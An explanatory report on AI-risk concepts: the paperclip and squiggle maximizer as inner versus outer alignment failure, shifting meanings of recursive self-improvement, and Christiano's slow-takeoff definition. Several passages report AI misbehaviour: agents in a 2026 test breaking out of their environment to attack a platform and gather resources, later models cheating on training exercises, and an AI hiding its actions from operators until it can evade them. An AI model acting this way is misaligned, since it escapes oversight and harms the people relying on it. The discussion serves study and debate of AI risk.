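Now suppose that a different company trains an AI to keep hospitals supplied, and nobody there mentions paperclips. The scoring is faultless, giving the AI high marks only when patients receive what they need. But in every hospital used for training, patients did well when the shelves were full of small bent pieces of metal, such as clips, needles and staples. The AI comes to want small bent pieces of metal, and nobody notices because in those hospitals the two goals lead to the same behaviour. Years later, the AI can rearrange matter as it likes.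 It no longer needs patients, and it can make the most pieces by making each one a few molecules across.

This is an inner alignment failure. The goal the company set was fine, so rewriting it would not help. The company would need to train the AI differently, test it in hospitals unlike those it was trained on, or find a way to look inside it and see what goal it had learned.

*The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment*, a LessWrong post, makes the same contrast with John and his AI, Mary. In the usual version, John asks for as many paperclips as Mary can get, and she follows the request literally. In the other version, he asks for a million dollars and a holiday in Bali, and Mary ignores him and makes paperclips. The post argues that if the first version were the only danger, something like Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics could control AI, but an AI that does not care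 what John tells it will not care about the laws either.

Either failure can produce the same outcome. LessWrong's wiki mentions an AI that fills the galaxy with tiny smiling faces, an example Yudkowsky published in 2008. The failure is outer if the AI's designers told it to maximize smiles as a measure of happiness, and inner if they scored it on happiness but it came to care about smiles instead. "Paperclip maximizer" describes only what the AI ends up doing, which is probably why the name fits both failures.

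### What Yudkowsky said he had meant

Yudkowsky has explained the intended lesson at least twice, in slightly different ways. In one explanation, he contrasted the original meaning with a "misunderstood and widespread meaning". The original meaning was that if people hand the future to "just any superintelligence", its main goal may be something we would find nearly worthless, even if we were very open-minded about what has value. The misunderstanding was that the first human-level AI might appear in a paperclip factory, where it would mechanically follow orders and do too much of what its owners intended.

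His other explanation, given on Twitter, involved inner alignment. By January 2023, LessWrong users replying to *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?* were trying to work out what he meant. One concluded that the AI's builders "were aiming for a more useful goal", but the AI ended up with the goal of making paperclips. On this reading, tiny molecular squiggles are a better illustration than paperclips, because imperfect training is more likely to produce an AI that values some meaningless shape than one that values paperclips. In the same reply, the user also defended a version of the outer alignment story as "good and useful". In that version, an AI will do exactly what you say, so you have to be extremely precise, or it will satisfy the letter of the goal in a way that defeats its purpose.

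The explanation about worthless goals doesn't specify how the AI gets its goal, so the hospital and the office-supplies company would both illustrate it. The inner alignment explanation adds a cause for the goal, which only the hospital example fits.

### The wiki entry changes its name

Soon afterwards the wiki that LessWrong shares with its sister site, the Alignment Forum, adopted the narrower explanation. The older LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* had presented the example as one about "apparently innocuous values". Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, rewrote the entry, which became the Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*. The renaming happened by 5 April 2023, the date of an edit by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that follows two by Arnold in the page history.

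Arnold added a "Historical Note" to explain the change. He wrote that many people had taken the example to be about an AI instructed to make paperclips, and had drawn the lesson of outer alignment failure. In his first edit, he stated as fact that "the originally intended lesson was of inner alignment failure". In his second, he attributed this to Yudkowsky's own later account, writing "Yudkowsky has since stated".

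Greenblatt's edit drew less attention, but it weakened the entry's claims. He replaced "don't" with "seem unlikely to" in the statement that human values don't emerge spontaneously when something optimizes hard for a goal. He also changed the described danger from an AI that destroys us to one that destroys "most potential from a human perspective", but kept the label as Arnold had left it.

Most of the entry is still about paperclips. The Alignment Forum version defines a squiggle maximizer in terms of "paperclip-shaped-molecular-squiggles" and mentions squiggles once more at the start of the description. After that, the AI has "one simple goal of maximizing the number of paperclips", and the word "squiggle" does not appear again in the main text. The conclusions do not fit the new lesson either. They recommend that people program a safe AI explicitly with human values, or with the aim of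 working those values out. This addresses the outer failure by giving the AI the right goal, but it does not explain how to make the AI adopt that goal, which is the problem in the inner failure.

One reader objected to the renaming on the entry's discussion page. The reader granted that the new title might spread awareness of squiggles but thought it otherwise made no sense, because a literal paperclip maximizer, as people usually understand it, is not a kind of squiggle maximizer. The reader wrote that it was "just etymology" that the two were once the same, and that this did not settle what the words ought to mean now. On another page, a critic accepted that "paperclip maximizer" could mislead people but complained that the edits had removed a real concept, with its own lessons, from the record.

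Another reader liked the paperclip story for teaching newcomers, even though nobody expects it to happen as told. To this reader, the squiggle version seemed to be a theory about what a superintelligence would actually do after killing everyone, and they had seen no argument that squiggles were likelier than paperclips or anything else. There is at least a partial argument that an AI that wants as many of something as possible has a reason to make each one tiny, but an AI might not want a large number of identical things at all. In a separate forum thread, where someone had suggested giant mechanical clocks as an alternative, a participant guessed that about one in four uncontrolled superintelligences would spend most of their resources on squiggles. The participant admitted they had not thought about the question before that day and said the guess could be off by a factor of ten or even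 a hundred.

### Checking the restatement against the early texts

The inner reading is right only if the builders wanted something other than paperclips and the AI picked up its goal in training. The table compares the texts on these two points. One of them is Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where an AI that manages a factory "is given the final goal of maximizing the manufacturing of paperclips".

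| Text | Do the builders want paperclips? | Where does the AI's goal come from? |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky to the Extropians, 2003 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Bostrom's paper, 2003, on motives | Not stated | Not stated |
| Bostrom's paper, 2003, on risks | Apparently not | A mistake in designing the goal system |
| Yudkowsky to SL4, 2004 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, 2014 | Yes | Someone gives it to the AI |
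| Yudkowsky's restatement (inner alignment) | No | Training goes wrong |

Yudkowsky has good evidence that the factory story came later, since nobody in the texts of 2003 and 2004 asks for paperclips. But his argument is weaker if he blames careless readers for it, because one of the two people who introduced the example put the factory in a widely read book.

The early texts give the inner reading much less support. The 2003 passage about well-meaning programmers comes closest, because the programmers seem not to have wanted paperclips. But their mistake was in designing the goal system, and Bostrom wrote in the paper's abstract that it would be up to the machine's designers "to specify its original motivations". If designers write the goal directly into the machine, it has little room to acquire a different one in training. By today's definitions the mistake is therefore an outer failure,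 though not the one in which somebody asks for too many paperclips.

In the SL4 exchange, Yudkowsky also remarked that the other person must be thinking of a method "such as reinforcement on neural nets", which does not cleanly separate what an AI knows from how it scores outcomes. He seems to have considered this a special case and to have had in mind an AI whose goal was a separate part that its makers could specify. Modern systems are neural networks, and the inner reading depends on how people train them.

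None of this shows that Yudkowsky misremembers. The terms "inner" and "outer" alignment only came into use around 2019, so he could not have used them in 2003, and he may have had the idea without writing it down. But he sometimes told stories of the outer kind. *The Ethical Questions Behind Artificial Intelligence* (Conn, 2016) reports on a conference where Yudkowsky compared AI run amok to the broom that Mickey Mouse brings to life, which does what Mickey wants and then will not stop.

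The early texts therefore fit his broader explanation well, that a superintelligence might want something worthless, but they do not contain the cause he added when he brought in inner alignment. The outer and inner lessons give rival causes, so neither includes the other, and switching between them is not a retreat to a weaker claim.

### How people tell it now

The outer story remains common. In *Let's make paperclips!*, the computer scientist Arun introduces the example as one about "poorly specified artificial intelligence" and asks readers to imagine giving an AI a single objective. This version has aged worse than the other because current chatbots usually work out what a vague request means. A chatbot asked to order "as many paperclips as you can" will probably ask about the budget. That counts against stories of literal obedience, but it is no evidence about what an AI would want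 if it had the power to ignore the request.

Other writers leave the cause aside. According to TDWI's *The Thought Experiment Behind AI Alignment* (2026), instrumental convergence makes the example "more than an amusing hypothetical", since an AI with almost any goal would have reason to protect itself and gather resources. There is now some evidence for this claim. In July 2026 more than a thousand OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test set up an unauthorized message board, and hundreds of them broke out and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, said that the agents had worked hard to get better internet infrastructure because it might be useful in general. The goal of passing a test was enough to lead them to gather resources.

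"Squiggle" has not caught on. GreaterWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a mirror of the LessWrong entry, lists 14 related posts published after 5 April 2023. Five have "paperclip" in the title, including two from 2025, and none has "squiggle". Some forum writers have instead extended "paperclips" to mean any worthless thing an AI might fill the universe with, which is close to Yudkowsky's broader explanation.

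The inner lesson has fared better than its new name. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. When an interviewer for the podcast Clearer Thinking asked Soares why helpful chatbots should not reassure people, he used the book's analogy with human evolution, which he had also used for the sharp left turn. In one respect, the analogy illustrates inner failure better than paperclips do, because nobody would suppose that condom use was what evolution selected for.

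## Recursive self-improvement: a claim that was weakened

Yudkowsky told readers that they had missed the lesson of the paperclip maximizer. He also popularized the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI), but it was mostly other people who changed its meaning, and few of them said so. In 2008 the term meant an AI rewriting its own mind and quickly surpassing humanity. By 2026 many people in the AI industry used it for any AI help with AI research, including an engineer's coding assistant.

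### Good's explosion and Yudkowsky's loop

I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, before it was called recursive self-improvement. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

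This argument leaves out a premise. It shows that the machine could design a better one, but not how much better, or how hard the next improvement would be. If every machine is 10% more intelligent than the one that designed it, intelligence grows without limit. If the gains shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, it levels off about 21% above where it began. Chalmers later named the missing premise the proportionality thesis. It holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

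Good did not use the term "recursive self-improvement". Its origin is unclear, but Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credit Yudkowsky with popularizing it and think he may have coined it. In a blog post titled "Recursive Self-Improvement", dated 1 December 2008, he described a loop inside a single AI, which would change its own program while running ("rewriting your own source code in RAM"). For example, the AI might write itself a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. That would make it a slightly better programmer, which could then improve some other part of its mind.

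Yudkowsky argued that human progress has never included this loop. Inventions such as writing, science and computers helped people invent more, but human brains are much the same as they were ten thousand years ago. Once a mind could work on itself, he expected the process to either "flatline, or FOOM", according to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, a LessWrong repost. FOOM is his word for an explosive rise. He thought steady progress at a human pace was extremely unlikely, because it would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate.

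Some readers objected in the comments. One pointed out that computers were already helping to design the next generation of computers, and doing more of the work each time. Another argued that continued work on the same problem brings diminishing returns, and that this would apply to an AI working on itself. Yudkowsky answered that an AI with insight into its own basic algorithms would create a different type of feedback loop, so nobody could forecast it by extending past trends. The exchange shows that the wider meaning had already been suggested in 2008 and that he rejected it.

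### The wider use, and Lermen's objection

The wider meaning is now common. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply "recursive self-improvement" to using AI to speed up AI research. Their example is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found ways to cut the training time of language models by 1%. AlphaEvolve did not rewrite itself, and a single 1% saving falls far short of FOOM. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, is about AI companies automating large parts of their research and engineering. It predicts that each company's effective workforce will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AIs.

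Simon Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, argues that today's AI systems would improve AI through a different process from the one Yudkowsky described. Yudkowsky's AI understands its own workings, so if its working memory is too small for research, it can edit that memory directly. Today's systems have no such special insight. An AI doing research might notice that a model loses track of long tasks without knowing how to fix it. It would have to select better data, adjust settings and improve the training exercises, then see whether the scores go up, as its human colleagues do.

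Lermen expects self-improvement through automated research to be slower than Yudkowsky's version, because each cycle takes longer when an AI has to experiment on other systems instead of editing itself. He still thinks automated research will speed up AI development substantially. He considers a fast takeoff very likely under Yudkowsky's version.

The two processes also carry different risks, and the milder one looks worse in one respect. An AI that understands itself probably knows how its preferences are encoded, which might help it preserve them as it changes. Automated researchers would face the same alignment problem as human ones, and each generation of AI could drift further from the original goals. New models might also learn to cheat on training exercises that their less capable predecessors designed. Lermen expects both processes to end in a loss of human control by default.

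Lermen's point about mechanism is well supported. Yudkowsky had conceded something similar in the 2008 comments, where he wrote that an AI without insight into what its code was for would find it harder to rewrite itself, and that human programmers would probably drive most of its progress. Lermen's conclusion about speed is less secure, because trial and error can be quick if enough AIs are doing it. Whether self-improvement keeps accelerating depends largely on how fast improvements become harder to find, which Lermen does not estimate.

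### Cunningham's survey of definitions

Tom Cunningham is an economist at METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. In June 2026 he collected the terms that writers have used for AI-driven acceleration. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes 28 publications, from Good's article to a newsletter that Clark had just published. A chart has a row for each term and a column for each publication, in date order. A diamond marks the publication that coined a term, and circles mark later ones that adopted it.

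Cunningham found that most terms are never reused after they are coined. Examples include "PASTA" ("Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement") and "returns on cognitive reinvestment", which Yudkowsky introduced in 2013. Only a handful have become shared vocabulary, including "intelligence explosion", "singularity", "recursive self-improvement", "explosive growth" and a recent group of terms related to "software intelligence explosion".

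Cunningham gives no rule for choosing the publications. Many are by economists and forecasters who were introducing their own terms, so the chart probably makes one-off coinages look more common than they are in everyday discussion. The chart still shows that a shared term can change its meaning. In 2021 "explosive growth" meant that the world economy grows by more than 30% a year, and a 2024 paper used nearly the same threshold. In 2026 Tom Davidson and three coauthors used it for any growth faster than exponential, with no minimum rate.

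Definitions of recursive self-improvement differ on whether AI must do the work alone and whether progress must speed up. The table compares five from the survey.

| Definition | What counts | Must AI do it alone? | Must progress speed up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2007 | An AI with a deep understanding of its own design improves itself | Implied | Not stated |
| Bostrom, 2014 | An early AI designs a better version of itself, and so on | Yes | It might, if the process lasts long enough |
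| Davidson and coauthors, 2026 | AI systems become increasingly capable of designing and improving themselves | Not stated | Yes, into an intelligence explosion |
| Favaro and Clark, 2026 | An AI designs and develops its own successor "fully autonomously" | Yes | Not stated |
| Clark's "prosaic" version, 2026 | The productivity of AI companies speeds up, and the gains compound | No | Yes |

Bostrom's "might" is much weaker than Good's "unquestionably". The last two rows are more surprising because Clark contributed to both in the same month. He and Marina Favaro, a colleague at Anthropic, gave the autonomous definition in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) and added that "we are not there yet". They described three possible futures. In one, progress stalls. In another, AI does most of the development work and the gains compound, but people still set the direction and judge the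 results. Only the third involves "full recursive self-improvement", with AI systems building their own successors.

In his newsletter, Clark distinguished a "maximalist" version of recursive self-improvement, an AI smart enough to design its successor autonomously, from a "prosaic" version, a compounding speedup in the productivity of the AI companies themselves. The future with compounding gains, which Favaro and Clark thought Anthropic was probably heading into, is therefore a kind of recursive self-improvement in the newsletter but falls short of it in the essay. Readers could get different answers from the two texts about whether recursive self-improvement is under way, although the facts in both are the same.

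### Two loops, only one of which runs away

The following example shows how much depends on the strength of the loop. Suppose AIs do all the research on AI software and their computing power stays fixed, so AI can improve only through better software. Software doubles when the same computers can run twice as many copies of an AI, or when some other improvement is equally useful. Let r be the number of times software doubles each time the total amount of research ever done doubles. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) defines r this way, building on an earlier report by Daniel Eth and Davidson.

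Each doubling of software has two effects. It uses up the easier improvements, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. It also doubles the rate at which the AIs do research. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is 1.2, the research needed grows by a factor of 1.78 while the speed doubles, so the time falls. If r is 0.7, the research needed grows by a factor of 2.69 and the time rises. Starting from a doubling that takes 12 months:

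| | First doubling | Second | Third | Total for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1.2 | 12 months | 10.7 months | 9.5 months | about 6 years |
| r = 0.7 | 12 months | 16.2 months | 21.7 months | about 53 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. In both cases AI improves AI without human help, and the two would look the same at the end of the first year. But only the loop with r = 1.2 keeps speeding up. On paper it would go through infinitely many doublings in a little over nine years, much like Yudkowsky's sum of 1996. Davidson and Houlden avoid this by assuming that r falls towards zero as software approaches its limits.

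The illustration also assumes that doubling AI labour doubles the speed of progress. Davidson and Houlden's middle estimate is that it increases the speed by only about 23%, because researchers working in parallel get in each other's way and because experiments need computing power as well as ideas. With that correction, the first three doublings take 12, 11.6 and 11.2 months if r is 1.2, and 12, 13.1 and 14.3 months if r is 0.7. The loops diverge more slowly, but each doubling still takes less time than the last if r is above 1 and more time if r is below 1.

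Nobody knows whether r is above or below 1 for AI research. Davidson and Houlden put it between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle estimate of 1.2 and a 60% chance that progress would at first accelerate. They started from data on image recognition, where r was about 1.4, and made adjustments that raised it to 4 and then lowered it. They warn that the results depend heavily on guesswork. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill blame the disagreement among experts on flawed data and models.

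A shortage of computing power could also stop recursive self-improvement, unless more thinking can make up for it. Whitfill and Wu looked at how four AI companies divided their spending between researchers and computers from 2014 to 2024. In one model, researchers and computers substituted for each other easily, which would make runaway improvement possible. In another, which counted the experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, they hardly substituted, and a loop driven by software alone would probably stall. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 data points and could not tell which model was right.

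### What METR's researchers measure instead

In July 2026 Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who had both worked on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, wrote in a METR research note (2026) that they had decided not to use RSI as a technical term. They said everyone takes it to mean some feedback from what models can do to how models improve. Some people, including Elon Musk, apply it to any such feedback. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others, including Favaro and Clark, for a process that runs without people.

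The note lists LessWrong among those who count any feedback as recursive self-improvement, but Lermen had cited LessWrong's wiki in support of the narrow meaning. The definition he quoted, "making improvements on one's own ability of making self-improvements", does not specify how the AI does this or how fast, so both sides could plausibly cite it. The economists' paper also kept the name in its title, presumably because readers would look for it.

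Cunningham and colleagues ask whether there is a "self-sustaining acceleration" rather than RSI, meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers, the supply of chips and other outside inputs stopped growing. They estimate the strength of each link in the loop from better algorithms to more capable AI and back to better algorithms, then multiply the results. A product above 1 means that progress accelerates.

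Two of the links have rough estimates. The efficiency of algorithms and the effort going into research have both been tripling every year, which gives a return to research of about 1. This is much the same quantity as r in the illustration. The response of AI capabilities to better algorithms comes out at about 6.5, when capabilities are measured on an index from the research group Epoch AI. The unknown link is how much one extra point on that index raises research productivity. Call it x:

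1 × x × 6.5 > 1, so x must be above about 0.15.

One point is roughly the gap between two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. If switching from the older to the newer made Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive, acceleration would sustain itself. To estimate the real figure, the economists started from February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineers. Sixteen points later, Anthropic staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that is a gain of about 9% per point. This is below the 15% threshold, and the economists think the staff were very probably overestimating.

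That is some evidence against a runaway so far, but it is an average over a period in which AI went from barely useful to very useful. The economists think the gain per point has been rising and do not rule out crossing the threshold soon. They also point out that an acceleration could begin and then fade. Suppose training an AI has two steps, each making up half the cost, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if that step became free, the total cost would fall by only half.

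Good's explosion is a further claim. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in a finite time, and they reply to Good that full automation does not guarantee one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds that such growth is impossible unless the time each loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. Progress could still be faster than exponential without an explosion.

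### Is the wide use a mistake?

People who use the name for any AI help with AI research can reasonably argue that the loop is real at any strength. A savings account compounds at 1% interest just as it does at 10%. In the illustration, the AIs with r = 0.7 are plainly improving themselves, and it would be strange to withhold the name because they are doing it too slowly. If the definition required a runaway, nobody could say whether recursive self-improvement had begun until they knew whether it would run away.

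The broad claim was true long before anyone worried about it. As Yudkowsky's reader said, computers were helping to design computers well before 2008. Cunningham and colleagues remark that the term could apply to almost any technology since the dawn of humanity if a technology only has to contribute to its own improvement. The broad use is accurate, but it gives no grounds for expecting Good's explosion or Yudkowsky's FOOM unless someone also says how strong the feedback loop is.

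The wide reading is weak in the sense this report uses, because an AI that designs its successor alone is also helping with AI research, but an AI can help with that research without being close to designing anything alone. It is harder to tell whether a particular writer weakened Yudkowsky's claim or only borrowed the name. Lermen wrote in response to the 2008 account, and Clark distinguished a bold version from a milder one. Many engineers who talk about RSI have probably never read the post, and for them the name is more like "the Singularity", which several claims shared.

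### The announcements of 2026

AI companies used the name freely in 2026, and their statements are easy to misread. In February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company said had helped build itself. FAI's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026) treated this as an example of recursive self-improvement. OpenAI said the model had accelerated research projects "spanning months or years across all of OpenAI", which means it helped people with their projects rather than designing a model autonomously.

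After Favaro and Clark's essay appeared, OpenAI wrote that it saw "early signs of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in today's systems", according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The Japanese company Sakana AI opened an RSI Lab. The article called the potential for RSI "distant". OpenAI and Anthropic both had AI writing about 80% of their code that spring, so the contrast between OpenAI's "early signs" and Anthropic's "we are not there yet" may reflect only what each meant by the name, not a lead for OpenAI.

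In September the programmer Simon Willison joked that it was "RSI day" at OpenAI, which had published two pieces on recursive self-improvement, one of them without spelling out the abbreviation. Willison (2026), in *4 posts tagged "recursive-self-improvement"*, defines RSI as "when AI systems help train their successors". One of the OpenAI pieces included a chart of its median researcher's daily spending on coding agents, which rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. This is good evidence that researchers found the agents useful, but it does not show how much of the work the agents could have done alone.

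Anthropic made a stronger claim in a November video for investors, before it sold shares to the public. Its cofounder Tom Brown described "compute multipliers", improvements that make it possible to train the same model with less computing power. With a multiplier of four, 25 chips do the work of 100. Brown said that "as we approach recursive self-improvement", Claude would discover such multipliers "entirely by itself", so that they would arrive faster and faster. That forecast includes autonomy and acceleration, and an 80% share of the company's code would not be enough to confirm it.

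A researcher named Yang made a similar distinction in an interview with Der Spiegel (2026). Yang said that AI that writes most of a company's code is not yet genuine recursive self-improvement, because people still decide which part of the code to improve and the AI is not good enough at judging its own results. Favaro and Clark also found that Claude was weakest at choosing goals, but they reported some progress. Anthropic chose 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked various Claude models what they would have done next. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. On a comparison set where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

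### What would a ban forbid?

The choice of meaning matters most if the name is written into law. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligent AI permanently and to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. If lawmakers also tried to ban recursive self-improvement by name, what the ban covered would depend on which meaning they chose.

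A ban on any AI help with AI research would close down a hypothetical company where 5,000 AIs run experiments day and night to produce a better model and one person approves their plan every Monday. It would also forbid the 1% saving from AlphaEvolve and most of the ordinary work at Anthropic and OpenAI, where engineers would have to go back to writing code by hand. Supporters of a pause might welcome that, but others who thought the ban was only about runaway machines would find that it also covered autocomplete for programmers.

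Under Favaro and Clark's definition, the same company could argue that it was within the law because a person still set the direction, even though its progress might be extremely fast. A student could be breaking the law if a small model retrained itself overnight without supervision and improved only a little. A ban in these terms would therefore need to specify how much human involvement is enough, and companies would have an incentive to provide no more than that.

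A ban on Yudkowsky's version would cover a system that rewrites the algorithm it is running on. It would exempt the imaginary company, whose AIs work on a separate model, and nearly all current research. This would be the easiest ban for the industry to accept, and according to Lermen, it would miss the process companies are actually pursuing.

Lawmakers could instead forbid self-sustaining acceleration, which is closer to what Good feared. But a company cannot know for certain beforehand which experiment will cause it. Companies would therefore have to report how much each new model raises their research productivity, and stop if the figure went too high. The economists' threshold of 15% is far too rough for this, and they say that AI companies have published little of the data needed to improve it.

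In June 2026, Anthropic briefly made Claude Fable 5 less effective for customers, without telling them, at tasks such as building the systems that train large models, because recent models could speed up their own development. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers were outraged, and Willison reported that the company backed down. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, pointed out that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own research. Howard did not want to slow recursive self-improvement, but he argued that anyone who did should forbid the leading company to use its top model for frontier AI work and let everyone else use it.

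*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, defines superintelligence as any AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Del Schlangen objected in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. A ban on recursive self-improvement in the wide sense would invite the same objection, because AI companies already say they are doing it.

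## Slow takeoff: a name that came to mislead

"Recursive self-improvement" still sounds dramatic, although many people now use it for something modest. "Slow takeoff", by contrast, sounds reassuring, but its best-known definition describes a world economy growing faster than it ever has.

### From a denial to a forecast

In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about whether one AI project could suddenly leap ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson thought it could not, a view that would be true whether AI improved steadily for three centuries or never improved again. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* later used "slow takeoff" to mean that getting from human-level AI to superintelligence would take decades or centuries, whereas a fast takeoff would take minutes, hours or days.

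Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, revived Hanson's side of the argument ten years after the debate. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) contrasted "a breakthrough within a small group", which he called fast takeoff, with a continuous acceleration that many people contribute to. He expected the acceleration, and forecast that world output, the value of everything the world produces in a year, would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He used the same test to define "slow takeoff" in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, a short forum post.

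Output that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year, and output that doubles in one year grows 100%. At 3% a year, roughly the present rate, doubling takes about 23 years. Christiano added that an eight-year doubling (9% a year) would come before a two-year doubling (41% a year), so growth would pass through the rates in between. If output jumps after decades of 3% growth, the four years that end with the jump also contain a doubling, but they do not count as "complete" because the jump began before they were over.

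Christiano's forecast restates the older claim and asserts much more. Hanson could have been right even if AI had little effect, but Christiano's forecast would then be wrong. The forecast asserts less in one respect, because its test allows a sudden jump after the four-year doubling. Christiano was also not certain of it, and put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third, according to the blogger Scott Alexander in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

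Christiano's forecast was not slow by Bostrom's standard. He thought that some AI systems would push growth to perhaps 50% a year before better ones pushed it to 100%, with a gap of "years rather than months or decades" between them.

His main argument was that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which would already transform the world. He also put this in terms of money. If a company can raise a billion dollars to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier somebody could probably have raised half a billion to train one that would merely transform it, and would have had six months of enormous profits. Investors would not pass up those profits, so the weaker AI would come first and people would feel its effects.

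### Two worlds

The name can stray far from its ordinary meaning. For example, suppose two worlds have the same output at the start of 2028. In world A, output doubles by the start of 2032 and doubles again by the start of 2033. In world B, it grows by 3% a year until 2040 and then doubles in one year.

| Start of | World A ("slow") | World B ("fast") |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 100 | 100 |
| 2032 | 200 | 113 |
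| 2033 | 400 | 116 |
| 2040 | at least 400 if there is no collapse | 143 |
| 2041 | at least 400 if there is no collapse | 285 |

World A counts as slow because it completed a four-year doubling before its one-year doubling, while world B counts as fast because it went straight from 3% growth to 100%. Yet world A's economy passes 285 around the middle of 2032, and world B's doesn't reach that level until 2041. People in B could spend most of the 2030s much as they had spent the 2020s, but people in A would have to cope with a different economy within a few years.

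Output doubles in a single year in both worlds, so at that point they grow equally fast. But only world A gets a warning first, from four years of growth at about 19% a year. That could matter a great deal for safety, because governments and researchers could study powerful AI before it became overwhelming. However, a minister who hears that experts expect a slow takeoff may conclude there is no hurry.

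The dates don't affect whether a takeoff counts as slow or fast. World A would still be slow if its two doublings came in the 2090s. If World B's jump came in 2030, B would still be fast and would overtake A, reaching 212 by the start of 2031 while A, growing steadily, reached 168.

### Sooner than what?

Christiano had noticed that his use of "slow" was odd, since in a slow takeoff AI would apparently have "a larger impact on the world, sooner". Yudkowsky called this phrasing "disingenuous" in an online chat that September, where he commented on the essay line by line before Christiano joined and the two argued about it (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

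Yudkowsky objected to measuring "sooner" from the date of superintelligence. If that date is fixed, a slow takeoff does bring larger effects before it. But he pointed out that the date depends on what one believes about AI, and that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects to come later, counting from today. He thought an accurate graph would show the slow line starting to climb a little before the fast line peaks, and reaching its own peak afterwards. That graph compares world A with a world B that jumps in 2030, whereas Christiano's sentence fits a world B that jumps in 2040.

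Yudkowsky also thought that Christiano's essay had misdescribed the other side by portraying fast takeoff as growth that accelerates from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at about 5% until an AI killed everyone within seconds, so there would never be a year of 3,000% growth. He would call this "fast" by Christiano's test if an AI that takes apart the solar system in a few days counts as doubling world output. If not, his scenario contains neither a four-year doubling nor a one-year doubling, so it is neither fast nor slow by that test.

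Christiano joined the chat and, without defending the phrasing, replied that Yudkowsky's view had made poor predictions for 2015 to 2020. He asked what Yudkowsky would bet on for the coming years. Christiano expected AI to become gradually more useful in each field, with ever better coding assistants, for example. Once AI had doubled the speed of AI research overall, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. He thought AI would overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were, and saw no reason this would happen only once AI could double its abilities in ten seconds.

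### Does a slightly worse AI have slightly less effect?

The quarrel over wording reflected a disagreement about the forecast itself. Yudkowsky accepted that every powerful AI will have a slightly worse predecessor, but denied that the predecessor must have nearly as much effect. He said that chimpanzees have at least 95% of what makes a human brain work but far less than 10% of the human impact on the world. Similarly, nobody had launched a currency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas a year before Bitcoin and got 10% of its transactions.

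Yudkowsky's clearest illustration came from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, each neutron sets off a certain number of new neutrons on average. If a pile starts with 10,000 neutrons and each produces 0.999 new ones, fewer than one will be left after 10,000 rounds. If each produces 1.001, there will be about 219 million. The two rates differ by only a fifth of a percent, but an engineer who had seen only the first pile would have little idea what the second could do. Yudkowsky thought that AI improving AI might cross a similar threshold.

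He thought an AI's choices could also change abruptly while its abilities rose smoothly. An AI that can hide 95% of what it does from its operators has a reason to behave well and wait, because they would catch it misbehaving, but it loses that reason once it can hide everything.

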